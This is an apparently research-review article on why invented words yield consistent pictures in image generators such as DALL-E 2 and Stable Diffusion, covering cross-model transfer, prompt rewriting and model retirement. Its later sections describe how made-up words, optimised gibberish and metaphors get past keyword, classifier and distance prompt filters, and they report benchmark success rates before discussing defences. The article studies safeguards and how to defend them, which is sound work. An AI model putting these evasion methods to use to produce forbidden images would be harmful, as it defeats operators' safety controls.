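Results from Japanese support the explanation based on spelling and vocabulary. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that Iida and Funakura repeated the 2023 experiment with Japanese models in 2024 and found no kiki-bouba effect, even though Japanese speakers had shown the strongest effect in a study of 25 languages. People in these experiments usually perceive the sound "p" as sharp, but it occurs in Japanese words for round things, such as "pocha-pocha" ("chubby"). A model that learns from Japanese text could therefore associate "p" with roundness. The Japanese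 test may also have been less sensitive, because the directions meant to separate sharp from round were not different enough. However, Alper and Averbuch-Elor found the effect in Kandinsky, a multilingual generator, with prompts in Finnish, Indonesian, Hungarian and Lithuanian.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*, tested language models that accept both text and audio. They gave the models 2,930 made-up words as ordinary spelling, phonetic symbols and synthetic speech, and asked them to choose between opposites such as "sharp" and "round". The models' average results beat the baseline on 13 of 19 pairs of opposites. Audio helped more with "big" versus "small" and "fast" versus "slow", while text helped more with "sharp" versus "round". So even models that accept audio can match a made-up word to a shape from text alone. Their training data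 may have included descriptions of the kiki-bouba effect, though, and none of the tests involved generating images.

Chat models can also match made-up words to pictures without being told which letters should matter. In *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity*, Illion, Wang and Gabora (2026) asked people, ChatGPT and Gemini to invent words and make a picture for each. A second group of people and the two models then tried to match the words to their pictures in sets of ten. People got about 20% right, ChatGPT 40% and Gemini 50%, compared with 10% for guessing. Each model did best on pairs it had made itself, as would be expected if it used similar associations to make the pairs and to match them.

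Illion and colleagues removed invented words made by joining existing ones, such as "textneck". But an invented word can still suggest a real one less directly, so the results can't separate the effect of sound symbolism from that of fragments of real words.

### Between two concepts

If a string has associations with two subjects, its embedding could lie somewhere between them. In the blending experiment described earlier, Matsuhira and colleagues calculated such positions from the embeddings of two nouns:

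$$e=r\,e_A+(1-r)\,e_B$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the embeddings for the two nouns, and $r$ is the first noun's share of the mixture. Suppose "bird" is at (3, 4) and "bicycle" is at (4, −3). An equal mixture is at (3.5, 0.5) and has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. With nine parts bird to one part bicycle, the mixture is at (3.1, 3.3), and its similarity is 0.99 to "bird" and 0.11 to "bicycle".

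The experiment covered 1,000 pairs of nouns. A pair counted as a blend if both subjects appeared together in at least two of ten pictures. A second count covered pairs for which each subject appeared in at least two pictures, together or separately.

| Share of the first noun | Both subjects together | Both subjects, together or separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 15% |
| 30% | 35% | 41% |
| 50% | 62% | 86% |
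| 70% | 42% | 47% |
| 90% | 26% | 27% |
| All nine shares tested | 39% | 47% |

Blends are common near the midpoint and much rarer elsewhere. The order of the nouns was random, so the results for 10% and 90% should be about the same. The gap between them shows how uncertain these figures are, since each is based on only about a hundred pairs. The lowest figures may also include many false alarms, because an automatic detector was used to identify the subjects in the pictures.

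Some of the DALL-E 2 results look like mixtures. The bird string occasionally produced flying insects, and the bug phrase also produced other animals. A string between two concepts could give results like these, because the starting noise might tip each picture toward one concept or the other. But a string near a broad concept such as "animal" would also produce a variety of animals, so the pictures alone can't show that a string blends two concepts.

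It is also unclear whether typing a made-up word can produce the same kind of mixture, because Stable Diffusion receives a separate row of numbers for each token position. Matsuhira and colleagues mixed prompts of the form "a photo of a calf" and "a photo of a cave", whose rows mostly correspond by position. A made-up word that takes four tokens fills three more rows than a one-token noun, so its rows are unlikely to be a simple average of two nouns' rows.

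The end-of-text token might avoid this problem. In a second experiment, Matsuhira and colleagues compared two ways of converting embeddings into the form Stable Diffusion needs. The cruder method was less accurate at most token positions but about as accurate at the start marker and near the end-of-text token. In most settings, it produced blends at least as often as the other method. The researchers suggested that these two positions largely determine which concepts blend.

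The start marker can't be responsible for the blend, because it has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its row is the same for every prompt. If the end-of-text token determines the blend, a made-up word could produce a blend of the two nouns even when its other rows are very different from theirs.

The pictures that Matsuhira and colleagues generated for nonsense words don't test this, because they used the pronunciation encoder instead of CLIP's. For "blour", for example, the pictures mixed a flower and flour.

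### Accidents of the encoder

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that their strings were adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, meaning that the embedding of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is close to the embedding of "bird" even though the two look unrelated to a person. They couldn't measure the distance because they had only ordinary access to DALL-E 2. They could have measured it in the versions of CLIP that OpenAI had published, but DALL-E 2's own encoder might have embedded the string differently.

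The conjecture describes where the string's embedding lies, but not why it lies there. If the fragments "apo" and "plo" move the embedding towards that of "bird", the two will be close, as the conjecture requires. Accident is a separate explanation only if the embedding's position has no recognisable source, such as a fragment or a letter pattern.

Accidents of this kind must exist, if only because there are so many possible strings. CLIP's 49,152 tokens can form about 3 × 10<sup>37</sup> sequences of eight tokens. If just one in 10<sup>24</sup> of these had an embedding near "bird", about 30 trillion sequences would still be near it. Nearly all possible sequences are gibberish, so most of those near "bird" could well be gibberish too.

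Research on prompt recovery shows that a computer can find such strings. The aim is to start with a picture and find a prompt that would produce something similar. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, looked for tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ whose text embedding best matches the embedding of a picture $x$:

$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\;\cos\bigl(E_{\text{text}}(t_1,\dots,t_n),\,E_{\text{image}}(x)\bigr)$$

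Here $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{image}}$ are CLIP's two encoders. A program can't change a token slightly, as it can a number, so the method adjusts lists of numbers, replaces each list with the nearest real token, and uses the resulting score to decide on the next adjustment. The prompts it finds often mix fragments and symbols, in no sensible order, with a few recognisable words, so not everything in them is accidental. Stable Diffusion can still turn these prompts into pictures that resemble the original.

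A search program can succeed even if such accidents are rare, because it tests many possibilities and follows the ones that improve the score. Daras and Dimakis typed in a limited number of strings by hand, but their task was easier. A string found by trial and error counts as a success if it consistently produces pictures of any one thing, while prompt recovery has to match a particular picture.

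Fraser's unpronounceable strings give a rough idea of how often this happens in Stable Diffusion. More than half had no measurable effect, but "wtxmtb" got a perfect score. Accident can therefore reasonably explain an occasional string, though too little is known about "wtxmtb" to rule out that it contains a fragment that means something in a caption.

### Telling the explanations apart

Blending is compatible with any of the other three explanations. Fragments, letters and accidents may explain why a string has a certain embedding, while blending describes what the generator may draw from that embedding. In a portmanteau, for instance, two fragments could place the string's embedding between those of two subjects, and the generator could then mix the subjects.

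The word-fragment and letter-pattern explanations also overlap, because a cluster such as "cr-" is a fragment of many words, and an encoder could learn its associations from all of them together. Both explanations therefore fit Fraser's finding that words built from sound clusters give more consistent pictures than random strings.

An experiment could separate these explanations by changing a string in three ways and generating images from each version with the same seeds. The table shows the results each explanation predicts if it alone is at work.

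| Change | Fragments | Letters and sounds | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the suspected fragment and replace the other letters | the subject stays | the shape follows the new letters | the subject changes |
| Change the spelling but keep the pronunciation | the subject changes if the fragment is lost | the shape mostly stays | the subject changes |
| Replace each letter with another from the same group, such as "k" with "t" | the subject changes | the shape mostly stays | the subject changes |

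The first change distinguishes explanations based on fragments from those based on accidents, and the other two distinguish both from explanations based on letters and sounds. Because any new spelling could introduce its own fragments, the experiment would need many strings and several versions of each.

Blending needs a different test. For a string with embedding $e$, the closest mixture of two concepts has the share

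$$r^*=\frac{(e-e_B)\cdot(e_A-e_B)}{\|e_A-e_B\|^2}$$

If "bird" is at (3, 4), "bicycle" is at (4, −3) and the string is at (4, 1), the best share for "bird" is 28/50 = 0.56. That mixture is at (3.44, 0.92), only 0.57 from the string, while the string is 3.2 from "bird" and 4 from "bicycle". This would be good evidence of a blend if random strings are usually farther from the line between the two concepts. A share below 0 or above 1, or a large remaining distance, would count against a blend. If the string is a blend, the generator should also draw similar pictures from the string and the mixture.

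"Snudgeoid", which produces robots in Stable Diffusion 1.5, would be a good string to test first, because the model is available for inspection and the word has no obvious source. "Snujoid" has a different spelling but roughly the same pronunciation, and "snudgeax" keeps the beginning but drops "-oid", the ending shared with "android". Sixteen pictures from each string would show whether the robots depend on "-oid", on the rest of the word, or on the exact combination.

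## Does the same made-up word work in different models?

A made-up word that works in Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not work with a different generator or text encoder. Testing it in other models also helps explain why it works. An effect that comes from fragments of real words should often carry over, because many models learned from similar captions. But if a string's embedding is close to that of "bird" by accident, there is no reason to expect the same in another encoder.

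In the most direct comparison, Millière (2022) gave made-up words to both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini, the small generator that drew Crungus. Despite their names, the two models have little in common. DALL-E mini doesn't use diffusion (the step-by-step removal of noise), was trained on different data, and uses the tokenizer from the language model BART rather than CLIP's.

| Made-up word | Intended subject | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
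|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | butterfly | butterflies | butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | butterfly | butterflies | mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | bird | birds | houses |
| eidelucertlagarzard | lizard | lizards | houses |
| Woldenbüchel | German-sounding place | German or Austrian village | German or Austrian village |
| Valtorigiano | Italian-sounding place | old Italian town | old Italian town |
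| Beaussoncour | French-sounding place | historic French town | 17th-century French portraits |

Millière writes that many macaronic words, which join pieces of foreign words for the same thing, worked in both models, but he doesn't give a number. Even a few successes are informative, because two tokenizers can split the same string in different places. The four merges in the earlier example split "lower" into "low" and "er", but four merges learned from "tower", "power" and "flower" could split it into "l" and "ower". A word that works in both models despite such a difference probably doesn't depend on one exact set of tokens.

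The houses are harder to interpret. Millière suggests that DALL-E mini may have treated both strings like invented French place names, since the strings and the houses all look French. This is plausible, but he thought of it after seeing the pictures. DALL-E mini might also draw houses for many odd strings, and testing a few random ones would have helped check this. He offers no explanation for the mushrooms.

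The evidence that Crungus carries over to other models is weaker. Fraser writes that the word produced a consistent creature across models and platforms, but gives no counts. The measurements cover only Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Do larger models respond more strongly?

Some of Millière's words worked in DALL-E 2 but not in DALL-E mini, and he saw no clear cases of the reverse. He suggested that larger models trained on more data might be more susceptible to macaronic words, because they learn stronger links between pictures and word fragments from several languages.

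The way he found the words could produce the same pattern. Suppose someone designs 100 words, each model draws the right subject for 60 of them, and success in one model doesn't affect the odds of success in the other. On average, 36 words would work in both models, 24 only in the first, 24 only in the second and 16 in neither. A designer who tests the words on the first model and keeps those that work would find that 36 of them also work in the second model and 24 don't. The designer would never find the 24 words that work only in the second model, even though the two models are equally susceptible.

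Millière seems to have developed most of his words on DALL-E 2, so this is a serious possibility. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of size, because the two models differ in too many other ways. A better test would compare a small and a large version of one generator, with the same tokenizer and training data, using words designed on each.

The idea is still reasonable, since the larger text-only encoders also did better than the smaller ones in Alper and Averbuch-Elor's test of sharp and round words. But that test concerned letters that suggest shapes, not fragments of foreign words, and it involved no pictures.

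### Encoders that never saw a picture

Most experiments described so far used generators that rely on CLIP. Newer generators often add another text encoder, as *oboro* (2025) notes, or replace CLIP altogether.

 The table shows which encoders some well-known generators use.

| Generator | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5-XXL and two versions of CLIP |
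| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL, plus a one-row summary from CLIP |
| SANA | Gemma, a language model |
| FLUX.2 | Qwen3 or Mistral, both language models |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images |

CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, so its training could link a fragment such as "oise" directly to photographs of birds. T5 learned from text alone, but it might still give "uccoisegeljaros" an embedding like that of "birds" if its training text contained enough of the foreign words. The image generator would also need to have learned to draw birds from such embeddings.

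The encoders also differ in how information moves between tokens. *Follow the Flow* (2025) notes that it flows only from earlier tokens to later ones in CLIP and Gemma, but both ways in T5. CLIP therefore gives the "ucc" in "uccoisegeljaros" the same numbers whatever follows it, as long as the tokens up to that point stay the same. In T5, its numbers can also depend on "jaros".

A made-up word that works in FLUX.1 could work because of either text encoder. To find out which, someone could give the word to one encoder and an empty prompt to the other, then swap the inputs.

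### How much of the encoder's work reaches the picture

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, studied what information Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 use from their text encoders. They replaced each token's embedding with its average over unrelated sentences, which removes the influence of the rest of the prompt. A second version kept more information by averaging only over sentences in which the tokens formed the same word. A third kept still more by also requiring the word to be in the same position. Another AI model then compared the resulting pictures with those made from the full embeddings.

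| Information that remains | Pictures judged at least as good as the originals |
|---|---|
| each token's own meaning | over 40% in most tests |
| also which tokens form a word | over 50% in most tests |
| also each word's position | about 65% or more in most tests |

The original pictures were judged at least as good as those from the richest version in 70% to 90% of comparisons, so the remaining context still helped somewhat.

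Text encoders have to join fragments into words even for ordinary prompts. T5's tokenizer splits about 32% of the words in a standard set of picture captions, including "cube", which becomes "cu" and "be". Neither piece has much to do with cubes, so the encoder must supply the meaning of the combination. No encoder learned "Uccoisegeljaros" as a word, and Spingarn and colleagues didn't test any words like it. They also left out one test set's misspellings and rare words, because the generators often failed on them with the full embeddings. Those failures suggest that altered words can be difficult for newer generators, but they don't show how those generators would handle a well-designed macaronic word.

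Their method could answer that question. A researcher could give FLUX.1 the averaged embeddings of the separate tokens in "uccoisegeljaros" and check whether it still draws birds. If it does, the separate tokens carry enough meaning to produce them. If birds appear only with the full embedding, the encoder must be creating the association when it combines the tokens.

Older generators depend much more on the encoder. With the richest averaged embeddings, the pictures were at least as good as the originals only 4% of the time for SDXL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Both use a U-Net, an older kind of image network, while the three newer generators use transformers. In a separate experiment with the same T5 encoder, the figures were 68% for a transformer and 26% for a U-Net. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also has a U-Net, so Fraser's scores might not hold for a newer generator even with the same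 encoder.

### Made-up words in Qwen-Image

Qwen-Image places the prompt inside a chat template, as if a user had sent it to a chatbot. The template adds five tokens after the prompt. In principle, these tokens could summarise the prompt, as CLIP's end-of-text token does.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that template tokens contain very little of the prompt when they leave the encoder. Replacing them with the template tokens from another prompt left the subject of the picture unchanged. The researchers also averaged the template tokens from 100 prompts and used the average with 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the old and new pictures was 0.99, although a few pictures changed drastically.

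The template tokens become important inside the image network, which has 60 layers called blocks. The subject passes from the prompt's tokens into the unfinished picture in the first block, and from the picture into the template tokens in the second. Later blocks draw on the template tokens to maintain the subject. When Li and colleagues stopped the template tokens from drawing on the prompt, an apple stayed largely intact, but it disappeared within two blocks when they instead cut the template tokens' connection to the unfinished picture.

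If a made-up word takes the same route, the embeddings of its own fragments must steer the picture at the very start, with little help from a summary at the end of the prompt. An accidental match would then have to take a different form from the one Daras and Dimakis proposed for CLIP's embedding. This is only a hypothesis, because Li and colleagues used ordinary prompts and traced the route in a faster version of Qwen-Image that ran for a single noise-removal step.

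In their work, Qwen-Image tended to draw a generic human portrait when the averaged template tokens left too little information about the subject, and it did the same for an empty prompt. A portrait is therefore poor evidence that an invented name means a person. This suggests using an empty prompt as a control.

Qwen-Image's encoder can also answer questions. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), researchers asked it whether an object mentioned in a prompt should be visible in the picture. Someone could similarly ask it what "coniglapkaninc" means and compare the answer with the pictures. The generator might not draw a rabbit even if the encoder answered correctly, because the same paper found that generators can draw an object that shouldn't be there when the encoder's output contains the information needed to leave it out.

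### When a chatbot rewrites the prompt

Many people now use image generators through a chatbot, which may change the prompt before the generator receives it. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, the chat model in the company's Responses API, a service for developers, automatically revises the prompt. In the guide's example, a user asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revision puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly.

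xAI's *Image generation* page describes a similar tool, in which the chat model writes the image prompt itself. The company also offers a direct route for people who already have an exact prompt. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page states that customers could not turn off rewriting for DALL-E 3 on its Azure service, and that the same prompt could lead to different rewrites.

A chatbot that receives "uccoisegeljaros" might pass it on unchanged. It might also recognise the pieces and write "birds", or take the word for a name and describe an imaginary creature. All three could produce consistent pictures, but only the first would test whether the generator responds to the string. With $w$ for the made-up word, $r$ for a rewritten prompt and $s$ for the subject of the picture, the chance of getting that subject is

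$$P(s\mid w)=\sum_r P(r\mid w)\,P(s\mid r)$$

Suppose a chatbot turns "snudgeoid" into a description of a robot eight times in ten. If the generator draws a robot for 95% of those descriptions and for 5% of the others, robots will appear in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the pictures. The generator would seem to read "snudgeoid" as "robot", even if it never received the word.

Rewriting can also weaken the effect of a made-up word that stays in the prompt, by surrounding it with familiar words. When Simonen and colleagues put unknown words into longer prompts, Midjourney's images often showed only what the familiar words described.

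OpenAI's Responses API returns the revised prompt with the picture, so a tester can check whether the made-up word is still in it. If the revised prompt also changes between runs, trying new seeds alone isn't enough. The tester should group the pictures by revised prompt and also send the word to the image model as directly as possible.

### Tests on DALL-E 3 and later generators

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of harmless made-up words on a current commercial generator. The evidence for DALL-E 3 is an anecdote in a post from the software company Weaviate, which reported that "cagama gur gerano" produced a fantasy creature. The post's author had asked for two farmers talking about vegetables "with english subtitles", and DALL-E 3 still drew gibberish, which shows that bad lettering persisted but not that the lettering meant anything. The post doesn't mention prompt rewriting,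 and a chatbot rewriting the prompt could easily have taken the phrase for the name of a fantasy creature.

Simonen and colleagues' study of Midjourney 6.1 comes closest to a systematic test. Their prompts included altered words such as "tractoajrte", and they looked for prompts that were rare or absent in an index of 5.8 billion captioned pictures. But they chose the prompts to bring out default images and ran each one only once, so their results can't show how often a made-up word has a subject of its own. They also didn't know whether Midjourney rewrote the prompts, and version 6.1 is no longer current.

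The results differ from those expected of a hidden vocabulary, because unrelated prompts produced the same default images and a single prompt could produce several different ones.

### Models that change or disappear

A company can replace a hosted generator at any time, and a different tokenizer, encoder or image network in the new version could break the link between a string and its subject. Simonen and colleagues found that Midjourney 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar default images for the same prompt, while versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal ones. They had to estimate the version behind many of the pictures they collected from users by using release dates. Those estimates may be wrong because Midjourney sometimes tests a new model before making it the default.

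OpenAI now retires its image models quickly. When it announced the end of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in its API, it recommended gpt-image-1.5 and gpt-image-1-mini as replacements. It later scheduled both of these for shutdown on December 1, 2026, less than seven months after DALL-E's. Their successor, gpt-image-2, has a dated version from April 2026 and is due to shut down in February 2027. OpenAI promises at least three months' notice for image models, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown. That gives other researchers little time to read a paper and repeat its experiments.

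Models with downloadable weights don't have this problem. Fraser could still test Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2026, more than three years after its release, and anyone who keeps a copy can rerun "crashax" with the same sixteen seeds.

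## How do made-up words get past prompt filters?

Companies that run image generators forbid some subjects, such as pornography and graphic violence, and many check prompts before passing them to the generator. A made-up word can get past this check because it gives the generator a subject without naming it. How well this works depends on the filter, and ordinary sentences can often get past the same filters.

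There are three main kinds of prompt filter:

- A keyword filter compares the prompt with a list of banned words.
- A text classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to separate acceptable prompts from unacceptable ones.
- A distance filter turns the prompt into an embedding and measures how close it is to the embeddings of banned concepts.

A service can also use a general-purpose language model to judge whether a prompt is acceptable, or check the finished picture. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reported that Midjourney appeared to use a keyword list, while DALL-E 3 combined a list with a language model and a check on the picture. Companies publish little about their filters, so researchers often attach filters to Stable Diffusion themselves and test those.

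### A filter that bans birds

Suppose a service bans pictures of birds and puts "bird" on its keyword list. A simple filter looks for those four letters anywhere in the prompt, so it blocks "birds" and "birdhouse". But it lets through "uccoisegeljaros", a word for birds that Millière built from four languages, because nothing in it matches the list. The service could add that word, but the filter would still miss others that Millière made for birds, such as "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro". It also misses ordinary words like "sparrow" unless they are on the list.

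A text classifier trained on thousands of prompts labelled "bird" or "no bird" doesn't need an entry for every bird. It could probably block "a sparrow on a fence" even if that prompt was not in its training data. A made-up word is harder to classify because the training prompts contain little that resembles it. The classifier still outputs a label, but that label may be close to arbitrary. It could let through a made-up word that produces birds, or block one that would have produced a teapot.

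The filter may also process the string differently from the generator. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a filter's tokenizer, unlike CLIP's, may replace an unfamiliar string with an "unknown" label. This discards the fragments that produce the bird. Even a filter that keeps the fragments may have learned different associations for them, especially if its encoder wasn't trained on captions in French or Italian.

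A distance filter can avoid this mismatch by using the generator's own text encoder, but it needs a threshold. With $E(p)$ for the embedding of the prompt, $C$ for the list of banned concepts and $\tau$ for the threshold, the filter blocks the prompt if

$$\max_{c\in C}\cos\bigl(E(p),E(c)\bigr)\ge\tau$$

Suppose the banned text "a bird" is at (3, 4) and the threshold is 0.9. A made-up word at (12, 5) has a similarity of 56/65 = 0.86 to "a bird", so the filter lets it through. But a photograph of a sparrow at (4, 3) has a similarity of 63/65 = 0.97 to the made-up word, slightly more than its 0.96 to "a bird". The generator could well draw a sparrow from the made-up word.

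*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticises distance filters because a small change to a prompt can bring its similarity just under the threshold while the subject stays the same. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would catch the made-up word in the example, but would also block any harmless prompt with a similarity between 0.85 and 0.9.

### From prediction to tests

The 2022 papers on made-up words warned that such words might get past filters, but they didn't test any filters. Daras and Dimakis wrote that people might use gibberish prompts this way. Millière considered evocative words, such as mock-Latin names, a less obvious threat than macaronic words, which combine pieces of words from different languages. A keyword list can look for any pieces of English that the designer of a made-up word adds to it.

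Later tests have confirmed that nonsense can defeat a keyword list. In *MacPrompt*, macaronic words got past a keyword filter every time, and often got past a text classifier and a distance filter. These figures count every prompt that the filter let through, whatever the picture showed. Other studies used optimised gibberish, which is nonsense that a search program finds because its embedding is close to that of a chosen text. These results don't show that a person could get past a filter by copying gibberish from DALL-E 2's pictures, which is how Daras and Dimakis found theirs.

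Liu and colleagues tested how well several filters worked when the banned word was removed from a prompt. They started with prompts that each named one of 578 banned concepts, and an equal number of safe prompts. They then made two more versions of the unsafe prompts, one with the concept replaced by a synonym and one with it replaced by optimised gibberish. The table shows how often each filter classified prompts correctly.

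| Filter | Banned word present | Synonym | Optimised gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Distance between CLIP embeddings | 62.8% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

These percentages understate the changes. Half the prompts in every test were safe, so

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\,(\text{share of unsafe prompts blocked}+\text{share of safe prompts passed})$$

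The safe prompts were the same each time, so each one-point drop in accuracy means that the filter blocked two points fewer of the unsafe prompts. Optimised gibberish therefore reduced the share of unsafe prompts that the keyword list blocked by about 44 points, while synonyms, which are ordinary words missing from the list, reduced it by about 51.

The CLIP distance filter, which looks only at embeddings, treated the gibberish prompts differently from the originals, even though the search program had tried to give each pair the same embedding. Presumably the match was only approximate. The filter was also weak to begin with, because the other words in a prompt affect its embedding. The embedding of a sentence about a bird on the roof of a red car at night may not be especially close to that of "bird".

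Latent Guard, a filter by Liu and colleagues, addresses this weakness with a small trained network on top of the text encoder. For each banned concept, the network gives more weight to the related parts of the prompt. The filter's accuracy fell by only about four points when gibberish replaced the banned word.

The language model did better with gibberish than with the banned words. Liu and colleagues attribute its generally good results to its large-scale training, but that doesn't explain why gibberish should be easier. The model may have flagged text just because it was strange. The researchers could have tested this by adding harmless gibberish to the safe prompts, since a filter that reacts to strangeness would have blocked those too.

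### The T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled the 6,432 prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* to compare filters over a wider range of subjects. The prompts fall into 14 categories, from bloody scenes to company logos and copyrighted cartoon characters. They made two pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted the prompt as successful if an AI model judged at least one picture risky. That model agreed with human labels about 92% of the time.

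The table shows the share of prompts that still produced a risky picture with each filter in place, averaged over the categories.

| Filter | Prompts that gave a risky picture |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Keyword list | 12% |
| Text classifier | 17% |
| Two filters that check the picture | 66% and 51% |
| All four together | 9% |

The keyword list looks better here than such a list would in ordinary use, because it was built from the benchmark's own prompts. Zhang and colleagues made it because existing lists didn't cover all their categories. For most categories, they took the most frequent risky words in the prompts. For political figures, logos and cartoon characters, they listed the names that appeared there. The list detected 93% of the prompts, but a list written before seeing them would presumably miss many more.

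The two picture filters did worse partly because each covers only some subjects. One is good at recognising pornography and poor at almost everything else, while the other has nearly the opposite strengths. Neither was designed to detect copyright problems. A made-up word in the prompt can't hide a bird in the finished picture, but a picture filter can catch the bird only if it was built to detect birds.

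### Gibberish and fluent prompts

Zhang and colleagues then took 700 of the prompts, 50 from each category, and altered them with five automated methods. One produced optimised gibberish, and another replaced risky words with made-up ones. The other three used language models to write fluent English, and one of these relied on metaphors. The table shows the share of prompts that both got past each filter and produced a risky picture.

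| Prompts | Keyword list | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 19% |
| Optimised gibberish | 64% | 23% |
| Made-up words in place of risky ones | 17% | 40% |
| Metaphors | 41% | 52% |
| Two other kinds of fluent rewriting | 10% and 22% | 27% and 27% |

Optimised gibberish was the most successful method against the keyword list and the least successful against the text classifier. Zhang and colleagues explain that the gibberish contains no listed words, but its embedding is close to that of the original prompt. They describe the classifier as working on CLIP embeddings, so it can detect the risky subject from the same closeness that makes the gibberish work on the generator.

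This explanation is plausible, but the classifier might block any gibberish, as the language model in Liu and colleagues' test may have done. Harmless made-up words such as "Uccoisegeljaros" would make a good control. If the classifier blocked them as often as the risky gibberish, it would be reacting to the words' strangeness rather than their subject.

The unaltered prompts complicate the comparison because many more of them succeeded against the classifier than against the keyword list. No method scored below the unaltered prompts in any category with either filter, which suggests that prompts that already worked stayed in the count. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining prompts that a method turned into successes. With $a$ for the success rate after the change and $b$ for the rate before it, that share is

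$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

Optimised gibberish worked well only against the keyword list, where it succeeded about 63% of the time, compared with 5% against the classifier. Metaphors worked about equally well against both filters, succeeding about 40% of the time.

The prompts with made-up words don't fit the same pattern. By this measure, they succeeded about 15% of the time against the keyword list and 25% against the classifier. They did better than two of the three fluent methods against the classifier, but worse than metaphors against the keyword list. Zhang and colleagues conclude that keyword lists are vulnerable to made-up words and classifiers to fluent rewriting, but this describes the most successful method for each filter rather than a general rule about nonsense and fluent language.

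The low score for made-up words against the keyword list probably says more about the generator than about the filter. A prompt has to pass the filter and then produce the right subject, so

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{pass})\times P(\text{risky picture}\mid\text{pass})$$

A made-up word should almost always pass a keyword list. If 95% of these prompts passed, a success rate of 17% would mean that only about 18% of those produced a risky picture. In the rest, the model would have failed to draw what the made-up word was meant to stand for. But some prompts may have failed because they still contained another word on the list, and the overall success rate doesn't show how many failed for each reason.

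The 700 prompts also seem to differ from the full benchmark. With the keyword list in place, a random sample of that size should contain about 83 unaltered prompts that produce a risky picture, but this sample contained 17. The comparisons between methods are more reliable, since each method started from the same prompts.

When Zhang and colleagues used all four filters together, all five methods did much worse. Optimised gibberish succeeded 5% of the time, made-up words 9% and metaphors 25%, while the unaltered prompts almost never succeeded. The classifier usually blocks gibberish that gets past the keyword list, whereas a metaphor has a fair chance of getting past both.

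Other results suggest that fluent prompts are harder than gibberish to catch for filters that do more than match words. All five text filters that Qi and colleagues compared on sexual content missed fluent prompts more often than optimised gibberish in their main test sets. One classifier missed 38% of the fluent prompts and 3% of the gibberish. Gibberish is also easy to spot. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all the automated attacks they reviewed that didn't use a language model produced ungrammatical prompts, which a grammar checker could detect.

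Millière's suggestion that larger generators might be more susceptible to macaronic words remains open. In the T2I-RiskyPrompt tests, more capable generators tended to produce risky pictures from plain prompts more often, probably because they follow instructions better. The rate was 92% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 79% for version 1.4. But the tests of altered prompts used only version 1.4, so they can't show whether the same is true of made-up words.

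People may not need made-up words to get a forbidden picture. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) reports that prompts in ordinary language, written without automated search or access to the model, get past the safeguards of several state-of-the-art generators.

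## What catches gibberish prompts, and what does it cost ordinary users?

A service could stop every gibberish prompt by refusing any text its filter doesn't recognise, but this could also block harmless prompts that contain surnames, species names or misspelled vegetable names. A defence therefore needs to be scored on both the share of harmful prompts it misses and the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake (its false alarms).

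False alarms matter a great deal if most prompts are harmless. With $\pi$ for the share of all prompts that are harmful, $c$ for the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful is

$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)f}$$

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 99% of harmful prompts but also flags 1% of harmless ones, only about 9% of the flagged prompts are harmful. If it flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, about half of the flagged prompts are harmful.

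### Allowing only dictionary words

The simplest defence is to accept only prompts made of dictionary words. "Uccoisegeljaros" would then never reach the generator. Millière considered this idea in 2022 and objected that it would also block names and typing errors. Both are common, and Zhang and colleagues likewise note in their 2024 survey of attacks and defences that users often make typing errors. If just 1% of the words people type are names or mistakes, about 11% of twelve-word prompts contain at least one:

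$$1-0.99^{12}\approx 0.11$$

A bigger dictionary would reduce the false alarms, but no list covers every surname, village and cartoon character. The check also misses nonsense made of real words in an absurd order.

### Flagging improbable text

A language model can estimate how likely each token is, given the tokens before it, and a filter can block prompts that are too unlikely overall. The usual measure is perplexity. For a prompt with tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$ it is

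$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 500, the perplexity is 500. Ordinary text has a low value.

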